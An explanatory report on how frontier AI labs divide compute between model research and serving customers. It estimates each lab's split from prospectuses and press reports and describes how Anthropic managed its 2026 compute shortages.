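# How AI labs divide compute between training and serving models, and how racing duplicates effort

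## What do AI labs use their computing power for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use specialised computer chips mainly to develop new models and to run finished ones for paying customers. The chips' work is called compute, and people measure it in arithmetic operations, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or money. Compute is scarce and expensive. It was the AI company Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to the company's share prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). When a company uses chips for development, it cannot use them to serve customers at the same time. Several rivals also develop similar models at the same time, and it is unclear how much of that work repeats what another company is doing.

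A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of ability reached at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers the five largest in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of the company that owns Facebook; and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Google designs its own chips, while Anthropic rents chips mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell competing AI products, have invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, under agreements that either party can end on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public purpose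 alongside its stockholders' returns. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it was preparing in November to list on the Nasdaq exchange.

### From first experiment to release

A language model is a program that produces text, and training it means adjusting the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine its behaviour. Frontier labs publish little about how they do this, so the best-documented example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that released the data, code and logs for every stage of a model family called Olmo 3. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the chip time for training it at $2.75 million, a tiny fraction of a frontier lab's bills. Frontier labs train their models in much the same order of stages.

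Labs first use compute for experiments, in which researchers train models to test ideas about data, model design and training methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats researchers and compute as inputs that limit each other's usefulness, since researchers need compute to test their ideas and compute is useful only when there are ideas worth testing. To save chip-hours, the Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the large model. The team based many of its data choices on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Models that small often do no better than chance on mathematics or coding tests, which makes good and bad ideas hard to tell apart. The team therefore also measured how well a small model predicted the text of the test material, because this measure improves before the test scores do.

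Labs can't settle every question with small experiments, and finding new methods takes more compute than it used to. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) point out that labs also train some models they never release.

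Once the recipe is ready, the lab starts the final training run, which produces the model it will release. The run starts with pretraining, in which the training software feeds the model a large amount of text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and the model predicts what comes next. After each batch, the software works backwards through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Researchers track the average error, called the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model went through 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about nine and a half days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one heavy in mathematics and code and the other in long documents. The three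 stages together took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model.

A pretrained model can continue a piece of text but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training turns it into one. The lab first trains the model on worked examples and on pairs of better and worse answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan describes this as the stage where a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

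Post-training took the Olmo team about nine days. Much of that time went to running each stage several times, because theory gives little guidance about the right settings. When training on worked examples, the team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the model) side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. After the first release, it continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to make an improved version. That extension used roughly 113,000 chip-hours, about three times as many as the four learning-rate runs combined.

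Labs test their models throughout this process. Testing a model that reasons at length before it answers takes a lot of compute, because each question produces a long output. Ettinger and colleagues note that testing took a larger proportion of compute during post-training than before it. Counting only pretraining hours leaves this compute out. When the test results are satisfactory, the lab releases the model, and from then on the compute goes into answering customers.

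### Why "training versus inference" is the wrong line

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Labs use inference to serve customers, but they now also use a great deal of it in developing models. The popular picture, as Denain and Wu describe it, leaves this out by dividing compute into two big buckets, one for training models during development and one for inference for customers.

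Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of training that includes inference. Each step has two main parts. The model generates attempts, called rollouts, and then the software updates the model's parameters. Each update changes the model slightly, so the model has to generate fresh attempts for the next step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with pretraining, where the data stay fixed and most compute goes into forward and backward passes through the model. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, called reinforcement learning "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function" in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

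Inference's share of reinforcement learning depends mostly on the length of the answers. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts took 84% of reinforcement learning time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, and more than 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or longer. The survey's own measurements were lower, at 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with long reasoning. These are shares of time, and they probably overstate rollouts' share of the arithmetic because some chips stand idle while the longest answer in a batch finishes. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, Ettinger and colleagues put the compute for inference during reinforcement learning at about five times that for updating the model.

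Labs also use inference to generate training data for new models. A lab can have an existing model produce large numbers of proofs, programs or essays, keep the best and train the next model on them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a way to get around a shortage of good human writing.

Dividing compute by purpose is therefore more useful. Research compute is all the compute used to make new models, including experiments, data generation, failed runs and final training runs. Serving is inference for customers. A lab's internal use of its own models, such as when its engineers use them to write code, falls between the two.

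| Activity | Kind of calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, in experiments or the final run | Training | Research |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | Inference | Research |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | Training | Research |
| Generating data for the next model | Inference | Research |
| Testing a new model | Inference | Research |
| Staff using the lab's models | Inference | Internal use |
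| Answering customers | Inference | Serving |

If a lab moves a thousand chips from reinforcement learning rollouts to serving customers, it gives up some progress on its next model in return for more output today. Its total compute for inference stays the same, because rollouts are also inference, so the change shows up only when compute is divided by purpose.

Some of these categories overlap. Internal use becomes research when the staff's coding agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, work on the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly doing this work. Internal use is also costly. Rao said that the compute Anthropic's employees use could serve "billions of dollars of revenue" if it went to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes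 a public reporting scheme that groups staff use, testing and rollouts as internal inference, then classifies that work by whether it makes models more capable. Within serving, the scheme separates out customer conversations that a lab later trains on. Idle chips need their own category, since every lab has spares, breakdowns and new racks waiting to be switched on. Published accounts define these categories differently, which matters when comparing the share of compute that goes to each.

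### Which chips can change jobs

Most AI chips can both train and serve models. Anthropic uses three families of chips for both jobs: Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. By October 2026 it had added GPUs from a fourth maker, AMD. Rao said in the Sozai transcript that the company uses the three families "fungibly", and that it took years to be able to do so. Software tuned for one maker's chip does not simply carry over to another's, so Anthropic built its own compilers, which translate code into instructions for a particular chip. It also built what its prospectus calls an orchestration layer, which assigns each job to a suitable chip. A lab without such software would find it harder to switch its chips between training and serving.

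Chips differ in what they do well. Pretraining processes huge batches of text at once and needs thousands of chips to exchange results continually, so it depends on fast arithmetic and fast connections between chips. A model answering a question produces one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the model. *History Rhymes* explains that the chip can only do this as fast as it can fetch numbers from memory.

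Google has begun to build separate chips for training and inference. The TPU 8t, for training, links up to 9,600 chips in one group. The TPU 8i, for inference, has more memory bandwidth and three times as much on-chip memory as the previous generation. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both "can run various workloads", so a lab can use either chip for the other's job, but less efficiently. Google has since announced two more systems in the same generation. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes one as suited to very long inputs and the other to confidential inference. Chips take years to design, so Google had to guess the demand for inference well before it arrived. The more specialised hardware a lab buys, the more it commits in advance to a particular split between research and serving.

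Location is the harder constraint on moving chips between training and serving. Training benefits greatly from having its chips in one data centre, whereas Forethought notes that inference for customers spreads easily over many. When a training run ends, the lab can use the whole cluster to serve customers, but it cannot readily combine chips from a dozen scattered sites for one pretraining run. Scattered chips are still of some use to research because they can generate rollouts and data.

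### Train once, serve many

Training a model is a fixed cost, which a lab pays once however many people use the model, while serving costs grow with use because every answer takes more chip time. Epoch AI calls the underlying property "train once, deploy many". Training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

As a hypothetical example, suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $50 a year. One lab could serve all 100 million users, or five labs could each train a similar model and serve 20 million.

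| | Training | Serving | Total | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $60 |
| Five labs | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $100 |

Serving costs the same either way, so the $4 billion difference is all extra training. The lab with the most users can charge the least and still cover its costs, which helps it win more users. This pattern is familiar from the software business and tends to leave an industry with a few firms.

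The pull weakens as serving becomes more expensive. Labs can improve an answer by letting the model reason for longer, which uses more test-time compute (the compute a model uses to produce one answer). If long reasoning raised the cost of serving a user to $500, one lab would need $510 per user and five labs would need $550, so the gap would be 8%, down from 67%. Forethought argues on these grounds that a shift towards more inference for each answer could leave more room for small companies.

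Training is a fixed cost for any one model, but models age quickly, so a lab that wants to stay at the frontier soon has to pay for the next one and choose how much to spend on it. Epoch AI points out that a lab with twice the chips can run twice as many copies of a model and also train a better one, so its output more than doubles, at least while prices hold steady. Larger labs gain from this as well as from spreading the cost of training over more users.

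To judge the labs' choices, economists compare them with those of a social planner, an imagined decision maker who allocates resources to maximise the total benefit to everyone. A lab that takes 20 million users from a rival counts all their payments as a gain, while the planner counts only how much better off those users are with the new model. The planner also counts effects that don't appear in the lab's accounts, such as what other researchers learn from its work or the damage if a model causes an accident. In the example above, the planner would count the $4 billion of extra training as a cost, but would not necessarily choose a single lab. Users may value the differences between five models, five attempts at a hard problem may succeed where one fails, and a lab with no rivals could charge much more than $60.

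## How much goes to research and training, and how much to serving customers?

Research takes about half or more of compute spending at every lab where outsiders can work out the split. The evidence is patchy. Anthropic published a split in its share prospectus in October 2026, and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January. Outsiders reconstructed most of the other figures from leaked or reported accounts, and for some labs even the total is a rough guess.

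### Anthropic

Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went to research and development (R&D) and estimates that less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers.

A split like this needs a rule for chips that do both jobs. If a rack serves customers by day and generates training rollouts by night, the company could allocate its compute by hours, by number of tokens or by the reason it rented the rack. These rules can give quite different shares, so it's worth checking the estimate against other numbers.

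For comparison, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 split from articles in The Information, a technology news outlet. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI counts as research compute. It also reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 40% of revenue was left after the direct costs of providing the product. Epoch AI treated the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference for customers. That makes the split about 60% research and 40% serving.

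The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, the total that The Information reported separately for cloud computing. All these numbers come from the same outlet, so the match shows only that they are consistent. They also rest partly on the company's "optimistic" projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". If the direct costs included anything besides compute, such as customer support, then inference cost less than $2.7 billion.

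In 2025, Anthropic spent roughly 60 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. That ratio must have fallen in the first half of 2026. Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, up about 144% from the first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which puts revenue for the half-year at about $16.4 billion. At 60 cents per dollar, serving would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the whole compute bill.

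If serving took less than a third of the bill, it cost under 18 cents per dollar of revenue. The ratio could fall that far because of better software, higher prices for stronger models, or a narrower definition of serving, such as one that leaves out people who use Claude for free. The revenue figures show that the ratio fell a long way, but not which explanation is right.

Research spending grew quickly. At least $5.9 billion of the half-year's compute went to uses other than serving customers, compared with $4.1 billion of research compute in all of 2025, though some of the $5.9 billion may be staff use or idle capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors and a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan has a reason to put most of its compute into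 research even while customers are paying well for the rest.

In the third quarter Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than in the first two quarters together. The research firm Sacra calculates that revenue was 1.72 times this amount, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. The drop doesn't show a shift towards serving or towards research because, as Sacra points out, the ratio includes spending on things other than customers' requests. The spending also included $5 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which, according to the filing, "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

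AI labs' total compute spending is growing so fast that any estimate of the split is soon out of date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

### What Anthropic's September snapshot adds

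On September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown, Anthropic published three kinds of internal measurement, including how it allocates compute. The company said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Outsiders can count chips and electricity more easily than ideas.

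In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures are shares of research compute, so they don't show how Anthropic divided its compute between research and serving. If research took 70% of all Anthropic's compute that week, for instance, safety work would have taken about 4% of the total.

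The 12% is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether it covers only the compute for running AI agents or also the experiments they launch. The difference matters a great deal, since one agent can start a training job that uses far more compute than the agent itself. A single week is also a short sample, since a lab that starts a big training run on the eighth day would report very different shares for the following week. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together, and plans to let outside evaluators inside the company monitor the numbers.

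### OpenAI

Denain and Wu use an estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing that year was $6.8 billion. If the two figures are based on the same accounting, research made up about three quarters of that spending, leaving roughly $1.8 billion for serving customers.

In 2025 OpenAI's reported cloud bill rose to $16.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that about $8 billion of that, or half, went to research compute. Research spending therefore grew by around 60% in a year, but its share fell because spending on serving more than quadrupled as customer demand grew.

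Epoch AI also estimated the size of OpenAI's chip fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could, on paper, do the same number of arithmetic operations per second. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to work out which chips OpenAI had probably added each year, then divided the power among them according to how much each type draws. This gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill and the rental price of chips gave 1.64 million, so the total is fairly reliable. About 900,000 H100-equivalents went to research.

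Research spending covers staff and data as well as compute. OpenAI's R&D expenses were $19 billion in 2025, and less than half of that was for compute. Its total costs that year were $34 billion, according to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on an audited statement obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron. On these numbers, R&D was more than half of all costs and research compute was about a quarter.

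### MiniMax and Z.ai

The accounts of the two Chinese companies are more detailed and show an even larger share of compute spending going to research. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference. Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of the year. Research was 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai.

Both companies were small, with revenue of $53 million and $27 million in those periods, so the fixed cost of developing models was large next to the cost of serving. They also publish most of their models, so other firms can run them on their own chips, and that usage doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Z.ai's research figure covers fees paid to outside computing services but not hardware that the company owns or leases, so actual research compute was somewhat higher.

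We can learn little from these shares about how a large lab with many paying customers divides its compute. But they are a useful check on the method, because the numbers for these two companies come from published accounts, while those for OpenAI and for Anthropic in 2025 come from press reports.

### How much of research compute goes into the final training run?

Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Counting only those runs would therefore underestimate research compute by a factor of four to ten.

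To get these shares, Denain and Wu took each company's research compute spending over a year and compared it with the cost of training the models it released over a year starting one quarter later. The delay allows for the months between paying for a model's development and releasing it. For the Chinese companies they estimated the cost of each training run with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

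Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and lower values for reinforcement learning. They also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

A pretraining run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, needs about 3.4 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $6.7 million. The same run costs $3.6 million under the most favourable assumptions and $16.9 million under the least favourable. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different combinations of these values. Each simulation used the same price and utilisation for all the models, because a company that pays high prices for chips probably pays them for every model. Errors in price and utilisation therefore don't cancel out when the costs of several models are added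 up, so the ranges stay wide.

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The total is also uncertain. Denain and Wu use $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown has $142 million for just the last nine of those months. The two figures can hardly both be right, and if MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the full year, final runs took less than 22.6% of the total.

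All these shares are in dollars. A dollar spent on a final run buys more operations than one spent on experiments, because final runs keep their chips busy while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs took 10% of spending and achieved twice the utilisation of everything else, they would account for about 18% of the operations. They would remain a minority under any plausible correction of this kind. However, this finding rests on only three companies. OpenAI is the only frontier lab among them, and its figures are from 2024, before labs expanded reinforcement learning to its present scale.

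### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

These three labs belong to larger companies that also use AI chips for other purposes. To estimate how much compute a lab uses for research, one must first estimate how much it gets from its parent company, and most of the uncertainty comes from that first estimate.

To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI started with the chips Google had running at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has disclosed that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses. But Google Cloud also runs Gemini for business customers, and that part counts as DeepMind's. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half (range 20% to 61%) and 57% of the other half (range 40% to 81%). The average is 46%, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with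 a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.6 million.

The evidence on research alone is even weaker. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of costs in 2025 under "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research but also include philanthropy and legal costs. Epoch AI takes this as a mild hint that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for research. That would be 63% of the central estimate of DeepMind's total compute, but only 39% if the total was at the top of the range. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of all Google's compute, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 87% of the central estimate. DeepMind probably uses more of its compute for research than for serving, but these figures don't rule out the reverse.

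Meta Superintelligence Labs had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 0.6 to 1.6 million. Meta also uses its chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see and support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. In early 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital spending would go to this core business. Industry analysts on a podcast thought recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the AI lab. Epoch AI assumed the lab's share was between 33% and 80%, an assumption it described as "vibe-sy". None of these estimates separate the lab's research from its serving.

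SpaceXAI's compute is also harder to estimate because its parent, SpaceX, rents chips to Anthropic. The deal covers all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, according to clawdbytes (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI post. Epoch AI excludes rented-out chips from the owner's total. Assuming that every chip in SpaceX's buildings is used for Grok would overestimate the lab's compute, and even an accurate chip count wouldn't show how much of that compute goes to research.

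### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from units. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. At the end of the year its data centres drew about 74% as much power, by OpenAI's estimate, and its chips had 68% as much computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. All three ratios could be right. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, which would raise the year-end figures more than the annual bill. It also relies more on Google's and Amazon's chips, which cost less than Nvidia's.

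Similar problems arise when splitting one lab's compute between research and serving. Shares of spending match shares of operations only if the lab pays the same price for both sets of chips and keeps them equally busy, which generally isn't the case. Inference uses chips less fully than pretraining, so a dollar spent on serving buys fewer operations. And if short-term chips cost 50% more per hour than chips on a long contract, and a lab rents them mainly to handle a surge of customers, serving would make up a larger share of the lab's compute bill than of its chip-hours.

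A lab's research share also depends on how one counts the compute used when cloud companies sell access to its models. Anthropic pays for the compute when customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and this came to roughly 10% of its total compute in 2025. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, however, Microsoft paid for the compute and passed on 20% of the revenue to OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks the chips Microsoft used for this may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them as part of OpenAI's serving compute would lower its research share for 2025 from 50% to as little as 40%.

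Estimates based on gross margin, like the one for Anthropic in 2025, can miss the compute used to serve free users. Answering free users takes as much compute as answering paying customers, but a company might book the cost as marketing, and these estimates start from the direct costs of revenue.

Labs' use of their own models also makes the split harder to measure. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A lab that counts staff use as inference could therefore report a big rise in inference while serving no more customers than before. Epoch AI values this use at the price an outside developer would pay, which is more than the compute costs the lab because the price normally includes a profit.

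Idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones, and a lab needs spare capacity for the hours when most customers are online. If the lab measures its compute in dollars or chip-hours and has no separate category for idle chips, this spare capacity inflates the figure for serving or for research. Counting operations leaves it out. Epoch AI's estimates of H100-equivalents measure how much the chips could do, so they count idle chips the same as busy ones.

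### Does inference take two thirds of all AI compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on compute in 2025, and roughly $11 billion of that, a little under half, went to serving customers. Anthropic's estimate for the first half of 2026 is less than a third. None of the splits above is close to the common claim that inference now takes two thirds of all AI compute, if inference means serving customers.

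The claim could still be true of the industry as a whole, because frontier labs use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest labs together probably used less than half. The rest includes the chips that run Meta's recommenders and those that many other businesses own or rent to run AI models.

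An inference share for the whole industry is consistent with almost any split between inference and other uses at the labs. Suppose the five labs use 40% of the world's AI compute and inference takes two thirds of the world total. If everyone else did nothing but inference, the labs would spend 17% of their compute on inference. If everyone else spent 44% of their compute on inference, the labs would spend 100% of theirs on it.

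The industry figure is even less informative about a single lab. With an eighth of the world's compute, OpenAI could spend none of it on inference, and everyone else would have to average 76%. If OpenAI spent all of it on inference, that average would only have to fall to 62%. Epoch AI expects the top labs' share of the world's compute to rise, perhaps greatly, within a few years, which would make the industry figure more informative about them.

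The claim also mixes up the two ways of dividing compute. A lab might use a third of its compute to serve customers and two thirds for research, with half of the research compute going to rollouts, generated data and tests. Those research uses are also inference, so inference takes two thirds of the lab's compute while serving takes one third. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who took "inference" to mean "serving customers" would conclude that the lab does half as much research as it does.

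### The figures lab by lab

Percentages in the table are shares of research and serving combined, except where a row gives the total bill.

| Lab | Period | Unit | Research | Serving | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | Dollars | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Dollars; total bill $8.9 billion | Most | Less than a third | Downing, from the prospectus |
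| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | Dollars; total bill $9.9 billion | No split | No split | Sacra, from the amended prospectus |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Dollars | About $5 billion (74%) | About $1.8 billion (26%), the remainder | Denain and Wu; total from Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Dollars | About $8 billion (half) | About $8 billion (half) | Epoch AI, from reported accounts |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | Dollars | $142 million (79%) | $38 million (21%) | Epoch AI, from published accounts |
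| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | Dollars | $183 million (95%) | $9 million (5%) | Epoch AI, from published accounts |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2025 | H100-equivalents; total 1.0 to 2.6 million | Around 1 million, on weak evidence | The remainder | Epoch AI, from company disclosures and guesses |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | End of 2025 | H100-equivalents; total 0.6 to 1.6 million | No split | No split | Epoch AI, from chip purchases and guesses |

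## What do labs do when there is not enough compute for both?

A lab that runs short of compute can move chips from research to customers, limit how much customers use, or rent more chips at short notice. The best-documented shortage is Anthropic's in 2026. In the first three months of the year, its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion. By April it was limiting how much customers could use at busy hours. In May it rented a rival's data centre, and from July to September it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

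### How Anthropic allocates its chips

In May 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, explained on the podcast Invest Like the Best how the company allocates compute. The podcast's summary, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), describes daily meetings, but in the interview, which Sozai transcribed, the host speaks of a daily meeting "at one point" and Rao says only that "we meet a lot about compute allocation". Each team sets out what it would do with the chips, and the group discusses which use would bring the best return. The company can change the allocation quickly because most of the chips can do any of the work.

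Rao said there is "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even if that makes it harder to serve customers. Rao's reason was that the best models earn very high returns, especially from businesses.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 racks of chips, normally uses 600 for research and won't let research drop below 400. If demand jumps, it can move up to 200 racks from research to serving customers. After that it has to limit customers' use or find more chips. Rao didn't say how large Anthropic's minimum is. The host guessed that Anthropic splits its compute evenly between research, staff use and customers, and Rao neither confirmed nor corrected this.

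Labs can also switch chips between serving and model development at different times of day. Rao said a chip may serve customers in the morning and work on model development in the afternoon or evening. Axios' *AI's compute wars*, from April, cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. Research run on spare capacity at night loses a lab almost no sales. This schedule probably suits experiments, rollouts and data generation better than a large pretraining run, which occupies the same chips day and night for weeks.

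### Limiting what customers use

In April, Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. When the company capped use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, Axios reported. A lab that rations use therefore risks losing customers to another lab, in addition to the sales it misses during the shortage.

Anthropic eased the limits in May, after renting chips from SpaceX. According to podcastalpha's *Anthropic is Winning*, the company immediately doubled Claude's limits and removed caps for paying users of its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. At least some of the new compute evidently went to serving.

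A lab loses revenue when it blocks a developer's request, because developers pay for each token. Subscribers pay a flat $20 or $100 a month, so limiting their usage frees chips without immediately reducing revenue, though some may cancel later. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

A lab can also save compute on each answer by switching customers to a smaller model or letting the model reason for less time. One commentator, podcastalpha, claims that Anthropic shortened the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.7 to save scarce chips, and that the answers got bad enough for many developers to go back to version 4.6. But Rao described Opus 4.7 as more efficient than the previous model, so using less compute per answer doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was rationing.

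The podcast's host asked Rao why Anthropic hadn't raised prices, the textbook response to a shortage. Rao said prices had been fairly stable and the biggest change had been a cut when the company launched Opus 4.5. Customers had been using cheaper models for jobs that needed Opus, and after the cut their use of Opus rose far more than expected. Anthropic cut prices again in the third quarter, while it was paying extra for short-term compute. OpenAI was cutting its prices aggressively at the time, according to Sacra, so an increase could have driven customers away.

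Labs can still use prices to steer demand without raising them across the board. Anthropic discounts work that doesn't need an immediate response, which lets it run those jobs when chips are free. It also charges two and a half times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5, which gives customers a reason to use a cheaper model for simpler jobs.

Delays are harder to interpret. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists delaying new customers among the options for a lab without enough compute. Holding back a new model would also reduce demand, but labs have other reasons to do that. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to a limited group, and Rao said this was because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. The limited release also left the company with fewer users to serve, whether or not that influenced the decision.

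### Why labs have to choose years ahead

A lab can't get a gigawatt of compute within a week of ordering it, so most of these measures are ways of coping with a decision the lab made a year or more earlier. Rao said the compute Anthropic received in early 2026 came on a schedule it might have set 12 months before.

Forecasting is difficult because small differences in growth compound. If a lab's need for compute grows by 10% a month, it will need 3.1 times as much after one year and 9.8 times as much after two. At 15% a month, those multiples are 5.4 and 28.6. Rao calls this range the "cone of uncertainty". He said that "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business", and that a company that buys too little can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier. He spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute.

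Anthropic's leaders have described their attitude to this risk differently. Rao said the company wants to plan for the upper end of the range. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against overbuying, and Axios reported that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much.

Anthropic has since committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to a November 2 amendment to its prospectus that Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later, the company raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

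Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is conditional or can be terminated, which leaves about $682 billion firm. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments that Anthropic expects to make, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

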